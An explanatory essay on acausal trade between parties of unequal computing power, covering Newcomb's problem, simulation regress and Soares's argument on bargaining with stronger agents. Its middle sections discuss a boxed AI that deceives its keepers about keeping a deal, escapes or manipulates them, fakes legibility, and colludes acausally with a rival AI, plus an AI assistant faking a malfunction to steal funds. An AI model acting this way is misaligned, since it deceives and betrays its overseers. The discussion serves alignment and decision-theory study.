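# Acausal trade between parties of unequal computing power

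## Trade without contact, and the ways two parties can be unequal

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who have no causal contact. They cannot exchange messages or payments, and neither will ever see what the other did. Each does something the other values because it expects the other to do the same. Acausal trade is a topic in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its aims and beliefs. It grew out of a long argument over whether two people who cannot communicate have any reason to cooperate in a game they will play only once.

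Suppose two civilisations, Ash and Birch, live in galaxies moving apart too fast for any signal to pass between them. The people of Ash want gardens to exist everywhere, including in places they will never visit. The people of Birch feel the same way about monuments to the dead. Ash is a dry, rocky world where gardens struggle, while Birch is wet and fertile but has hardly any stone. Scholars on Ash use what they know of how life develops to work out that a people like Birch's very probably exists, and roughly what it would want. They see that if Ash spent its spare labour on monuments and Birch on gardens, there would be many more of both than if each people pursued its own wish at home. Scholars on Birch reason the same way about Ash, so Ash carves monuments for Birch and Birch plants gardens for Ash.

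The story works only if people care about things beyond their own horizon, which is not very unusual. It is harder to explain why Ash doesn't cheat. Ash could keep its labour for its own poor gardens and hope that Birch plants anyway, and nobody on Birch would ever find out.

### Two puzzles about keeping the bargain

Game theorists know Ash's temptation as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an interview with a researcher who studies games between computer programs, uses a version that fits the story well. Each of two players either takes $1 for himself or gives the other player $3, and each cares only about his own money. Giving counts as cooperating and taking as defecting. With Ash's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

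| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ash defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Birch does, Ash gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. If Birch cooperates with probability *p*, Ash expects 3*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + 1 from defecting. The same holds for Birch, so both defect and get 1 each, though each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

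*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) works through this calculation for a similar table and rejects it. The calculation holds *p* fixed while Ash's choice varies, which is a mistake if the two players reason alike, because Birch mostly cooperates when Ash does. The players needn't reason exactly alike. If Birch makes the same choice as Ash 90 per cent of the time, Ash averages 2.7 in the table above by cooperating and 1.3 by defecting.

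Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, isolates the same disagreement with a single chooser. She faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast her choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted she would take that box alone. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares assume the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. At that rate, people who take only the opaque box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. But the contents of the opaque box are fixed before she chooses, so whatever it holds, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking it alone.

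Newcomb's problem is half of an acausal trade, because the predictor gets nothing out of it. The two parties are also unequal, since the predictor knows the chooser's mind in detail while the chooser knows almost nothing about the predictor's.

The right choice in either puzzle depends on the decision theory the agent follows. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act by its effects. Carving a monument on Ash does not make anything grow on Birch, so a causal reasoner defects, and for the same reason takes both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperation with a player who thinks exactly as you do as "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does not cause one. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act that would be the best news to learn it had chosen, so an act can be worth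 choosing as a sign of a good outcome even if it does not cause one. Logical decision theory is a family of theories, including functional and updateless decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the chooser and the predictor's model of her to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine them giving different answers to the same sum.

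Evidential and logical reasoners both take one box in Newcomb's problem, and both can cooperate with a player who thinks as they do. They disagree about correlations that involve no reasoning. If a lesion caused both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself were harmless, an evidential reasoner (on the simplest form of the theory) would give up smoking because it would be evidence of the lesion. A logical reasoner would smoke, because the lesion is not a prediction of anyone's decision.

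Philosophers have not settled this. Causal theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, and some add that a sensible person would cultivate a disposition to take one box beforehand, even though the act itself is irrational. Such training helps in Newcomb's problem because the predictor examines the chooser afterward, but no preparation on Ash, however early, affects what Birch expects. A thoroughgoing causal reasoner therefore has no more reason to commit to the bargain than to keep it. Acausal trade is open to agents who use evidential or logical decision theory, and whether those agents are rational is a separate question.

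### Why two agents cannot both simulate each other

Even if both peoples are willing to trade in principle, Ash still needs a reason to expect Birch to plant gardens. In many accounts of acausal trade, Ash gets one by simulating Birch, which means running Birch's decision procedure, or an exact copy of it, to see what it decides.

But Birch's decision depends on what Birch expects Ash to do. The simulated Birch therefore builds a simulated Ash, which builds another Birch, and so on: A(B(A(B(…)))). *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes the same problem for two programs that each try to simulate the other and then copy what they see. The recursion never ends, so neither program acts.

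Better engineering cannot let Ash and Birch each simulate the other's whole deliberation step by step, because such a simulation takes at least as many steps as the run it copies. Let *T*<sub>A</sub> be the number of steps in Ash's whole deliberation, *T*<sub>B</sub> the number in Birch's, and *c* the few extra steps each needs to act on what it has learned. If Ash simulates all of Birch's deliberation, *T*<sub>A</sub> is at least *T*<sub>B</sub> + *c*. If Birch also simulates all of Ash's, *T*<sub>B</sub> is at least *T*<sub>A</sub> + *c*. Together, these imply that *T*<sub>A</sub> is at least *T*<sub>A</sub> + 2*c*, which is impossible. Faster hardware doesn't help, because it reduces the time each step takes but not the number of steps. At most one of the two can simulate the other in full, and only if the other's deliberation takes fewer steps than its own.

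Wolpert (2000), in *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I*, uses a more general argument to prove a related limit, that even a finite universe without chaos cannot contain two scientists who are both infallible in their calculations about it. A trader needs far less than infallibility about everything, so his theorem applies less directly to Ash and Birch than counting steps does.

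The step-counting argument is weakest at its first premise, which covers only simulation, not prediction in general. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson 2013) discusses the Time Hierarchy Theorem, which shows that some tasks that take *n*² steps can't be done significantly faster by any method. No all-purpose predictor can therefore forecast every agent in much less time than the agent itself takes, but a predictor can still forecast many particular agents with little computation. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld mentions a program that loops ten times and then cooperates. Anyone who reads its code can predict that it will cooperate without running the loops.

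Writers disagree about how often such shortcuts exist. Aaronson doubts that they exist for Newcomb's predictor. A person could base her choice of boxes on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an even number of letters, so he argues that a reliable predictor must hold a model detailed enough to be a second copy of her. (He concludes that the chooser can't be sure she isn't the copy, and that if she is, her choice affects the boxes in the ordinary causal way.) Yudkowsky and Soares require much less, and allow that the predictor might work from a mental model or a page of notes. Aaronson's argument seems right about someone who is free to choose on whimsical grounds and might well do so. It is weaker for would-be traders, because an agent who profits from another's correct forecast has a strong incentive to decide on grounds that are easy to forecast.

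Two parties can avoid the regress even if they have equal computing power. Kovarik and colleagues describe a method, devised by Oesterheld, in which each program has a small chance of cooperating immediately, without simulating the other. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its move. If the chance is 1 per cent, the nesting stops after 99 layers on average, the innermost program cooperates, and each program above it does the same. This is consistent with the counting of steps, because each program simulates a sample run of its opponent, with new random draws, rather than the run the opponent is actually making. Two agents can also avoid the regress by proving things about each other's code, since a finite proof can replace an endless nest of simulations.

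So if trade required each party to fully simulate the other, nobody could trade, not even perfect equals. When one party fully simulates the other, the second must use a less complete model. Some inequality in modelling is normal, even between equally capable agents.

### Three inequalities that people run together

"Stronger" and "weaker" can mean at least three things when describing the parties to such a trade. Here, the stronger party can compute in detail what the weaker party will do, and the weaker party can't do the same in return. This inequality of computing power differs from an inequality of access, where only one party can inspect the other's code or design, and from an inequality of resources, where one party has more to offer.

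A variation on a tournament that Filan entered shows how parties can be unequal in computing power alone. Contestants submitted short programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program could read its opponent's code, and the organisers disqualified any that ran too long. Many contestants resorted to crude checks for telltale strings of text. If the organisers had given one contestant a thousand times the running time, the programs could still have read each other's code and the prizes would still have been the same for everybody. But that contestant's program could have run its rivals' programs to the end, while they still searched its text for strings.

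Parties who match in everything else can have unequal access to each other's workings. Oesterheld imagines a charity that hands its donation decisions to an AI system and publishes the source code. A second charity of the same size, on the same hardware, could run an equally capable system and keep its code secret. It could then read the first charity's code without revealing its own. Oesterheld also points out that a person has no source code for anyone to run. Even a party with ample computing power might have only a vague model of a particular human because it lacks information about them. Aaronson likewise distinguishes being unable to work out what someone will do from being unable to gather the information needed to start.

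Two parties with equal computing power can still be unequal in resources. For example, two exact copies of one agent could run on identical machines, with one controlling a barren moon and the other a galaxy. Each would know how the other thinks because it knows how it thinks itself, but the copy with the moon would have very little that the copy with the galaxy could want.

A party can also be ahead in one of the three and behind in another. Soares and Fallenstein describe a rich and competent AI system that plays the stock market, and a human researcher who has obtained its source code and can use it to predict how the system will respond to a demand for money. The system has more wealth and presumably computes faster, but in their examples the researcher's access to the code is enough to extract $100 million if the system reasons badly about prediction.

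In open-code tournaments, each program can read the other's source code. Parties that can't exchange signals don't have this access, so Ash has to infer what Birch is like from physics, biology and a general understanding of minds. A party with great computing power can model a huge number of possible civilisations in detail, but it can't determine from computation alone which of them exist.

The usual account of acausal trade sets two conditions. Each party must be able to predict what the other will do, and the weaker one must be able to do something the stronger one values enough to trade for. The second condition concerns resources, and even perfect predictors can fail to meet it, as the copy on the moon may. The first concerns computing power and access, and it seems to exclude any party that is far too weak to model its partner. But it can't require full simulation, because that would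 exclude equals too. Perhaps a coarse model is enough, one that gives only the other agent's general type or a few facts about its policy, as long as the weaker party would have chosen differently if it had been facing a cheat. The chooser in Newcomb's problem needs only two facts about the predictor, its record and its rule for filling the box. The puzzle gives her both, whereas Ash would have to work out their equivalents for itself.

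## How well the weaker party must tell an honest partner from a cheat

Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, argues that most weak parties would make the same choice whether their partner was honest or a cheat. He was responding to a hope he often met among people who follow logical decision theory, that a powerful AI system with no interest in humans might still leave them a few stars because agents who follow that theory cooperate with one another. Soares helped develop functional decision theory and thinks the hope rests on a misreading of it.

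### The argument

His reasoning has four steps:

1. A logical decision theorist pays another party only if it expects to get more of what it wants by paying.
2. It gets more by paying only if the other party's choice depends on whether it would pay.
3. A weaker party that judges its partner by general type makes the same choice whether that partner would pay or cheat.
4. So a logical decision theorist who deals with such a party keeps everything.

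Soares changes Newcomb's problem to show that dependence is what matters. Someone sets out the two boxes and says only that she has already decided whether to fill the opaque one. She has not predicted the agent's choice. Logical decision theorists take one box in the original problem, but they take both here because the contents of the opaque box don't depend on their choice. They also defect in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will cooperate anyway and cooperating with it would give up money for nothing. The same reasoning applies to any party that cooperates whatever the other does, however long it thought beforehand.

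In the main example, some people hold an AI system in a box that only they can open. The system's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and the people would like half the universe in return for releasing it. They can't follow most of its code, but they recognise the general style of reasoning and estimate a 50 per cent chance that it would keep the deal. Their expected share is therefore a quarter of the universe, which is more than they expect from the next AI system somebody builds, so they release this one. But a system that was going to cheat would have looked the same to them, so cheating doesn't reduce the system's chance of release, and it doubles what the system keeps.

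In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares later compared the weaker party to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to her, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000, so she should buy only if the car has more than a four in five chance of working. It would be a mistake to estimate that chance from the proportion of working cars on the lot, because salesmen who can see that she can't tell a good car from a bad one will bring her the broken ones. The people with the key make the same mistake about their 50 per cent.

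The argument applies to partners who keep a bargain only when doing so benefits them. An agent that valued keeping its word for its own sake would keep a bargain even with a cooperate-rock. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI system would have such a value in a form that helped anyone, since they see human honour as a shortcut that evolution happened to find.

### What carries over to parties who never meet

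The people in this example are in contact with the AI system, and Soares thinks that contact would usually ruin them before they could consider any bargain, because the system would manipulate them or break out. Two parties that can't exchange signals don't face that danger, but the four steps still apply to them because none requires contact. Suppose Birch is now far stronger than Ash and can compute what Ash's scholars will conclude. If they conclude only that a civilisation of Birch's kind probably uses logical decision theory, they will carve monuments for Birch whether or not it plants gardens. Birch can work this out, so it doesn't plant any.

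Distance also removes some of the weaker party's protection. Thompson (2025) models people who live under a much stronger AI system that wants what they produce. If they can withhold their future output, the system has a reason to trade with them on credit instead of robbing them. They don't have to work out its intentions, because they can see whether it has paid and stop working if it hasn't. Ash will never see whether Birch planted anything, so it must tell an honest Birch from a cheating one entirely by reasoning beforehand.

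### How much difference is enough

Soares asks only that the other party's choice be sensitive to what the agent would really do. A little algebra shows how sensitive. Let the weaker party's cooperation be worth 1 to the stronger party, and let the bargain require the stronger party to give back a share *s* of that. The weaker party cooperates with probability *p* if the stronger party would honour the bargain, and with probability *q* if it would cheat. A stronger party that honours the bargain expects *p*(1 − *s*). One that cheats expects *q*. Honouring pays only if

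*p*(1 − *s*) > *q*.

If the weaker party asks for half, *p* must be more than twice *q*. If it asks for a hundredth, *q* only has to be below 0.99*p*. Suppose the weaker party cooperates with an honest partner 90 per cent of the time. Its chance of cooperating with a cheat then has to stay below these limits:

| Share asked for | *q* must be below |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.45 |
| 1/10 | 0.81 |
| 1/100 | 0.891 |
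| 1/1,000,000 | 0.8999991 |

Equivalently, (*p* − *q*)/*p* > *s*, which means a cheat has to lose a larger fraction of the weaker party's cooperation than the fraction it saves by cheating.

The formula assumes that the stronger party does its part only if the weaker one has cooperated. This is automatic in the box example, since the AI system can't do its part until it is out. At a distance, a stronger party can meet this assumption by computing the weaker party's choice first. A party that can't must do its part without knowing whether the weaker one has cooperated. It then expects *p* − *s* from honouring the deal, so the condition becomes *p* − *q* > *s*, which is slightly stricter. In the $1 and $3 Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a third of what the other player's cooperation is worth, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the probability that the other player cooperates by more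 than 1/3.

Newcomb's problem also has this blind form, because someone who takes only the opaque box gives up the $1,000 whether or not that box is full. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, the opaque box is full with probability *a* for those who take one box and 1 − *a* for those who take both. The $1,000 is a thousandth of the prize, so taking one box is better when *a* − (1 − *a*) is more than 0.001, that is, when *a* is more than 0.5005. Soares gives this figure, 50.05 per cent, to show how little skill the predictor needs. The threshold is this low because the chooser risks so little.

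Game theorists have studied a similar condition. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) considers players who each believe that their choice may leak to the other, perhaps through a guilty look. In *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014), a player who meant to cooperate but switches to defecting believes that another player will notice with probability α and defect in return. With the $1 and $3 payoffs, he expects $3 from cooperating with a cooperator and 4 − 3α dollars from defecting, so he cooperates only if α is above a third, the same threshold as before. If α is zero, the ordinary argument for defecting applies. But a leak needs a physical channel, and Ash and Birch have none.

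### When a coarse model will do

The algebra suggests that a weaker party can make up for a crude model by asking for less. Suppose Ash has a rough test that Birch would pass with probability 0.60 if honest and 0.59 if cheating. By cheating, Birch would lose one sixtieth of the cooperation it would get from Ash if it were honest. Ash can therefore ask for a hundredth of what Ash's monuments are worth to Birch, but not for a fiftieth.

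A weaker party can sometimes do much better than this by knowing only the rule its partner follows, even if it can't do the computation the rule depends on. In the comments on Soares's essay, a reader recalled an old example of Yudkowsky's in which players meet in many rounds, some public and some private. The smart players can compute in advance which rounds will be private. The others can't, but they can otherwise follow the smart players' reasoning. If the smart players had a rule of defecting in private, the others would foresee it, even though they couldn't tell when it would apply. The smart players therefore do better to cooperate in private too. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant the weaker players to be as limited as humans, and that they could simulate the smart players faithfully except for that one computation.

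Asking for a smaller share doesn't help if the weaker party's model leaves out what distinguishes an honest partner from a cheat. Both can use logical decision theory, so if the weaker party knows only that its partner uses it, *p* equals *q* and no share is small enough. A payment isn't worth making just because it is small. Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, where he argues that a superintelligence need not gain more from leaving humans even a trivial amount of sunlight than from keeping it.

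Soares insists that the comparison between honest and cheating partners must hold everything else about the partner fixed and ask whether the weaker party's decision about a particular system depends on what that system would do. Suppose human inspectors approve 90 per cent of the AI systems that would honour a bargain and 60 per cent of those that would cheat. Using these rates as *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.6 would support a request for up to a third. But if the inspectors are approving simple code, and honest systems tend to be simpler, a complicated system would gain nothing by becoming honest, since they would reject it either way. Logical decision theorists ignore the correlation with simplicity for the same reason that they ignore the lesion in the smoking example.

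Soares adds that the weaker party must also be able to tell how much its partner would give. If it cooperates as readily with a partner who would give a thousandth as with one who would give half, the stronger party will give a thousandth. A partner who gives a quarter keeps three quarters instead of a half, so giving half is the better policy only if the weaker party is less than two thirds as likely to cooperate with a partner who would give a quarter as with one who would give half.

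The weaker party must also check what the payment consists of. Soares imagines people asking for half the universe in diamonds and struggling to define "diamond" in terms that fit the other mind's concepts. Some readers objected that a superintelligence would know what people meant, probably better than they did themselves. That seems right, and it probably applies to a distant stronger party that can model the weaker one in detail. But the weaker party still has to check whether its partner would act on that understanding.

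### Requests for almost nothing

The required sensitivity falls with the size of the request, but even a tiny request requires some. Soares considers a request for one star system, which he puts at about 10<sup>−24</sup> of the resources in the reachable universe. Let *r* be the probability, on the stronger party's evidence, that the weaker party would have refused a cheat, and suppose that the weaker party would certainly cooperate with an honest partner. Then *p* is 1 and *q* is 1 − *r*, so honouring the deal benefits the stronger party only if *r* is greater than *s*. For cheating to be in its interest, the stronger party must put the chance that the weaker one was looking in the right place below 10<sup>−24</sup>.

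Soares thinks a superintelligence could become that confident with "75ish independent coin tosses" worth of evidence. The number is closer to 80, since 75 tosses leave a probability about 26 times too high. This is surprisingly little evidence, and the amount needed grows slowly as the request shrinks. Dismissing a request for one part in a million takes about 20 tosses' worth, and one part in a trillion takes about 40, so each time the weaker party divides its request by a thousand, the stronger party needs only about ten more. Soares also expects the evidence to exist, because people who try to read a mind and fail leave traces of the failure, and a system that could use a star's worth of resources to study those people would find those traces.

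The sharpest dissent comes from a commenter on the essay who accepts the argument about large shares. The commenter thinks the real dispute is whether an indifferent AI system would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living people want. In the commenter's view, Soares spends much of the essay refuting a demand for half the universe, and nearly concedes the smaller claim when he returns to it. The commenter also warns that a system which spared such a share might still kill hundreds of millions of people. The complaint has some merit, since Soares allows that his numbers may be wrong and that people might end up with a few kilograms of matter to run their minds on. He also grants that a star system is easier to get from an agent that values its last star little, because the agent's loss in the formula is then smaller than the star's share of the universe. Yudkowsky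 and Soares are firmer in their later page, where they deny that a superintelligence would give up resources to keep a promise to humans "even in small quantities".

Eighty coin tosses justify such extreme confidence only if they are independent. A superintelligence might have thousands of observations of people failing to understand it, but it would interpret them all using its own theory of how humans make decisions. If there is one chance in a billion that this theory is wrong in a way that matters, more observations won't bring *r* much below a billionth. Soares regards disbelief in such extreme confidence as a human habit, and a superintelligence may be able to check its theories far better than people can check theirs. Still, his reply is much more convincing when *r* is a millionth than when it is 10<sup>−24</sup>.

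It is also less convincing at a distance. Birch can't watch Ash's scholars fail to find the right fact, and it can't compute which possible versions of Ash exist. Suppose a billionth of the versions that Birch must treat alike would have refused a cheat, and the rest would have carved anyway. Giving a trillionth would then be worthwhile for Birch, unless it could arrange its gardens so that only the versions that would have refused a cheat valued them.

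A weak correlation between the two choices is not enough if it might be negative. Another commenter suggests that agents may be free to differ in how much correlation they see between their own decisions and others'. One agent might see a link with anything that attempts logical decision theory, and another only with near-exact copies of itself. People might have a slight influence on the first kind of agent, but the commenter compares this influence to shuffling a deck that is already random. A dependence that nobody understands is as likely to make *q* larger than *p* as the reverse, and if *q* is larger, the stronger party has a reason to cheat.

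### Partners who punish cheating

Soares grants that a stronger party could choose differently if it expects to deal with others who care how it treats cooperate-rocks. He imagines a world where a tenth of the players are cooperate-rocks and the rest cooperate only with players who would cooperate both with them and with the rocks. With the $1 and $3 payoffs, an agent that cooperates with everybody gets $3 per game. An agent that cheats the rocks gets $4 in each game with a rock, but the other players defect against it, so the best it can do against them is defect and get $1, for an overall average of $1.30 per game. If the punishers are a fraction *f* of the population and the rest are rocks, cheating yields an average of 4 − 3*f* dollars, which is less than the $3 from cooperating when *f* is above one third.

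He doubts that the real population looks like this. The count has to weight each partner by what it offers, and in his example the people with the key give away half of everything within reach. He expects few powerful agents to punish others for exploiting rocks, and he doesn't expect those few to offer enough to make up for such a loss. One commenter questions the second estimate because, if most agents want things that don't compete, distant civilisations might be able to offer a paperclip maker the equivalent of many universes, and the essay doesn't show that they can't. Both estimates concern the values of agents nobody has observed, so the one-third threshold is better supported than any claim about whether the universe falls above or below it. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, asks for only one planet and relies on a different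 outside incentive, which is that future simulators would reward AI systems for kindness.

### The incentive to be readable

If the weaker party refuses every partner it can't read, an honest stronger party loses a trade that both would have liked. This seems to give the stronger party a good reason to make itself legible, meaning to arrange its mind so that even a weak inspector can see what it will do. Soares agrees that this incentive exists but thinks the incentive to appear legible while planning to cheat is stronger. A cheat can look honest to an inspector who understands much less than it does, so looking honest is evidence of honesty only if the inspector would have caught a cheat.

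Two parties can fail to reach a deal even when both would gain from it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* distinguishes the strategy that turns out best in hindsight from the one that is best given what an agent knows when it chooses. People who refused to deal with an honest AI system made a mistake in hindsight, but refusing may have been the best rule available to them at the time, because a rule that accepted the honest system would also have accepted many cheats.

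A commenter on the essay considers what would happen if the weaker party could read any system that chose to be legible, and no system could manipulate it. The commenter concludes that small bargains would succeed, because only a system that would keep its side of the bargain could get out of the box, but that large ones might fail because of competition. Suppose the people demand half the universe from a system that wants paperclips, while a careless rival is about to release another system that wants staples. The first system can stay unreadable and let the people pass it over, on the acausal understanding that the second will fill three quarters of the universe with paperclips and one quarter with staples. The first then gets three quarters instead of a half, and the second gets a quarter instead of almost nothing. The people can't match this offer because they don't control the rival's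 release. Where the only competing partners are distant civilisations, the commenter thinks the people keep some leverage, since those civilisations can't offer a system more for betraying the people than they would gain from the betrayal.

Ash and Birch can't use legibility in its ordinary sense, because Birch can't show Ash anything. Birch could adopt a policy simple enough for Ash to derive from afar. But Ash wouldn't see Birch adopt it, and would have to work out whether a civilisation in Birch's position really follows that policy or merely benefits when others think it does.

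### Whether verification makes the bargain unnecessary

Soares also argues against bargaining with an indifferent AI system on the grounds that, to trade safely, people would have to verify that the system will help them because of a bargain. He thinks this property is more complicated than simply being disposed to help them, so anyone who could recognise it could also recognise a friendly system. They could then build a friendly system instead of trading. Or they could keep the indifferent one on a disk until it wrote the code for a new system that they could verify, one that would use 0.1 per cent of the universe for paperclips and the rest for what people value. If it refused, they could try a different system.

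This is plausible but unproven, as Soares partly admits when he says which way he would bet. Someone who can check that a particular mind keeps one kind of bargain isn't obviously able to design a mind with good aims, especially if the mind has made itself easy to check. A commenter also doubts that trying one system after another would reduce the share a system accepts by so much. The systems that people might create could all reject any offer below half, and whichever one got out could divide its half among the goals of the others. Each would expect more from that policy than from competing to accept the smallest share.

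Parties who never meet don't have Soares's alternative. Ash can't design a friendlier Birch, or keep Birch on a disk until it makes a better offer. However well Ash predicts distant civilisations, it can get gardens planted on Birch only if the existing Birch has a reason to plant them.

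## What changes when only one side can simulate the other

Soares's weaker party gets a bad deal because it would treat an honest partner and a cheat alike. A party that can simulate its partner avoids this problem because it can see what the partner is about to do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which exactly one player can simulate the other. She can give up an amount *c* of her payoff to learn the other player's action before choosing her own. If she does, she then plays her best response, the action that earns her most given what she has learned. The other player either never finds out whether she simulated him or can't react to it.

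### The trust game

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000.

Suppose Bobble defects with probability *d*. Alice's expected gain from trusting it, in thousands of dollars, is 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* = 25 − 125*d*, which is positive only if *d* is below 20 per cent. But if Bobble expects her to trust it, it gets 150 by defecting and 25 by cooperating, so it defects. Alice therefore walks out, and both get nothing.

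Bobble then shares part of the assistant's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sealed test environment and see what it will do. If it would cooperate, she hands over her savings and makes 25 − 7 = 18. If it would defect, she walks out and loses only the 7. With Alice's payoff first, the game is now:

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
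| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Cooperation needs a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own) where both players randomise. If Alice always simulated and Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save $7,000 by trusting Bobble without simulating it. But if she always did that, Bobble would defect.

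Alice has to simulate just often enough to make Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating earns Bobble 25 whether she simulates or trusts. Defecting earns it 150 if she trusts blindly and nothing if she simulates. If she trusts blindly with probability *t*, Bobble is indifferent when 150*t* = 25, so *t* is 1/6 and she simulates the other 5/6 of the time.

Bobble has to defect just often enough to make Alice indifferent between simulating and trusting. If Bobble defects with probability *d*, trusting earns Alice 25 − 125*d*, and simulating earns her 18(1 − *d*) − 7*d*, or 18 − 25*d*. These are equal when 100*d* = 7, so Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. Compared with walking out, Alice then gains an average of $16,250 (25 − 8.75 = 16.25, in thousands) and Bobble gains an average of $25,000. Bobble steals without being caught in slightly more than 1 per cent of games.

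The last section derived a condition for a weaker party to honour a bargain, and that condition gives the same 5/6. Alice's cooperation is worth up to 150 to Bobble, and an honest Bobble gives up 125, which is five sixths of that. Honesty is therefore worthwhile only if cheating would lose Bobble at least five sixths of her cooperation. Alice ensures this by simulating Bobble five times in six.

Alice simulates 5/6 of the time whenever simulation costs up to $20,000, because Bobble's payoffs don't depend on her costs. Bobble defects with probability *c*/100, so Bobble becomes more honest as simulation gets cheaper. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in all finite games, the simulator's strategy likewise stays fixed as *c* changes while the simulated player's strategy changes linearly, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibrium can jump.

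The old outcome also remains possible. If Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72 per cent of the time, a simulation has at most a 28 per cent chance of showing that Bobble will cooperate. That discovery would be worth $25,000 to her, so on average the simulation is worth no more than the $7,000 it costs. She walks out without running it, and Bobble has no reason to cooperate more often.

If Alice could commit to simulating Bobble slightly more than 5/6 of the time, Bobble would always cooperate, and Alice would average about $19,170 instead of $16,250. She can't make that commitment in a one-off game, because once Bobble is certain to cooperate, she would rather not simulate.

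Players can relax their checks more safely in repeated games than in one-off games. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) treats trust as a habit of checking a partner less often when checks are costly, and finds that this habit promotes cooperation most where the temptation to defect is large. In their one-off games, Alice, Ash and Birch must check more when the temptation is larger.

### Which player gains in other games

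If somebody pays Alice to simulate, so that *c* is negative, she always does it. Bobble then becomes the Stackelberg leader, the player who chooses first, knowing that the other will see the choice and respond to it. If simulation costs more than Alice could ever gain from it, she never simulates, and the game is the same as it would be without simulation.

Between these extremes, simulation helps both players when distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. Kovařík and colleagues call a game a generalised trust game if letting the simulated player openly commit to an action first would always leave both players strictly better off than any Nash equilibrium of the original game. They prove that in such games, if simulation is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium with some simulation that both players strictly prefer to every original equilibrium. (The proof assumes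 that when the simulator has several equally good responses, the other player doesn't care which one she picks.)

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation never hurts the simulator or helps the simulated player. Suppose two players each pick a whole number from 1 to *N*, and the simulator wins 1 if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't. With a large *N*, she loses almost every time unless she can simulate her opponent, in which case she can win every time.

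The ability to simulate can also hurt the player who has it. In what Kovařík and colleagues call the commitment game, the row player is the simulator and her payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player picks left, which earns him more than right whatever the row player does. She responds with down, so she gets 2 and he gets 1. But if he expects her to simulate him, he can pick right. She will see this and respond with up, since down would give her nothing. She then gets 1 and he gets 2.

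Her ability to simulate him makes this worse outcome possible, even though she can choose not to use it. If simulation is free, the original outcome also remains an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because the slightest chance that he will pick right by mistake gives her a reason to simulate him. If somebody pays her to simulate, only the worse outcome remains.

In another example, one player's ability to simulate the other hurts both. She invites him to join her in a startup. If he accepts, each earns 100, and he puts his share into a savings account with a four-letter password. If she guessed the password, she would end up with 200 and he with −10, but a wrong guess would send her to jail and leave her with −999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so she doesn't try. If she could easily simulate him, she would learn the password and take his money. He would foresee this and turn down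 the startup, so neither would earn the 100.

Sometimes both players do best when simulation lowers the simulator's payoff by a moderate amount. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Bob can offer Alice either a rigged guessing game, in which she would almost certainly lose 150, or a joint project worth 100 to each of them. In the project, she could gain another 100 by stealing his password. If she can't simulate him, he would choose the rigged game, so she walks out. If she can simulate him without reducing her payoff, she would steal his password, so he walks out. If simulating him lowers her payoff by 101, it is worth doing to avoid the rigged game but not to steal the password. Alice then simulates a quarter of the time, and Bob almost always chooses the project. She averages nearly 100 and he averages 75.

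Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard, in general, to determine whether simulation can benefit both players in a game. It is easy when simulation takes few resources and no two payoffs are tied.

### Whose distrust simulation removes

Alice is both the stronger party and the one who has to trust. Suppose Bobble could simulate Alice instead. If it learned that she would trust it, its best response would be to defect, and if it learned that she would walk out, its choice would make no difference. It does equally well by defecting without simulating her, so it won't spend any resources on simulation. Alice can work this out, so she walks out and both get nothing, as they did before either could simulate the other. Bobble's ability to simulate doesn't help because simulation removes only the simulating party's distrust, and in this game only Alice was distrustful.

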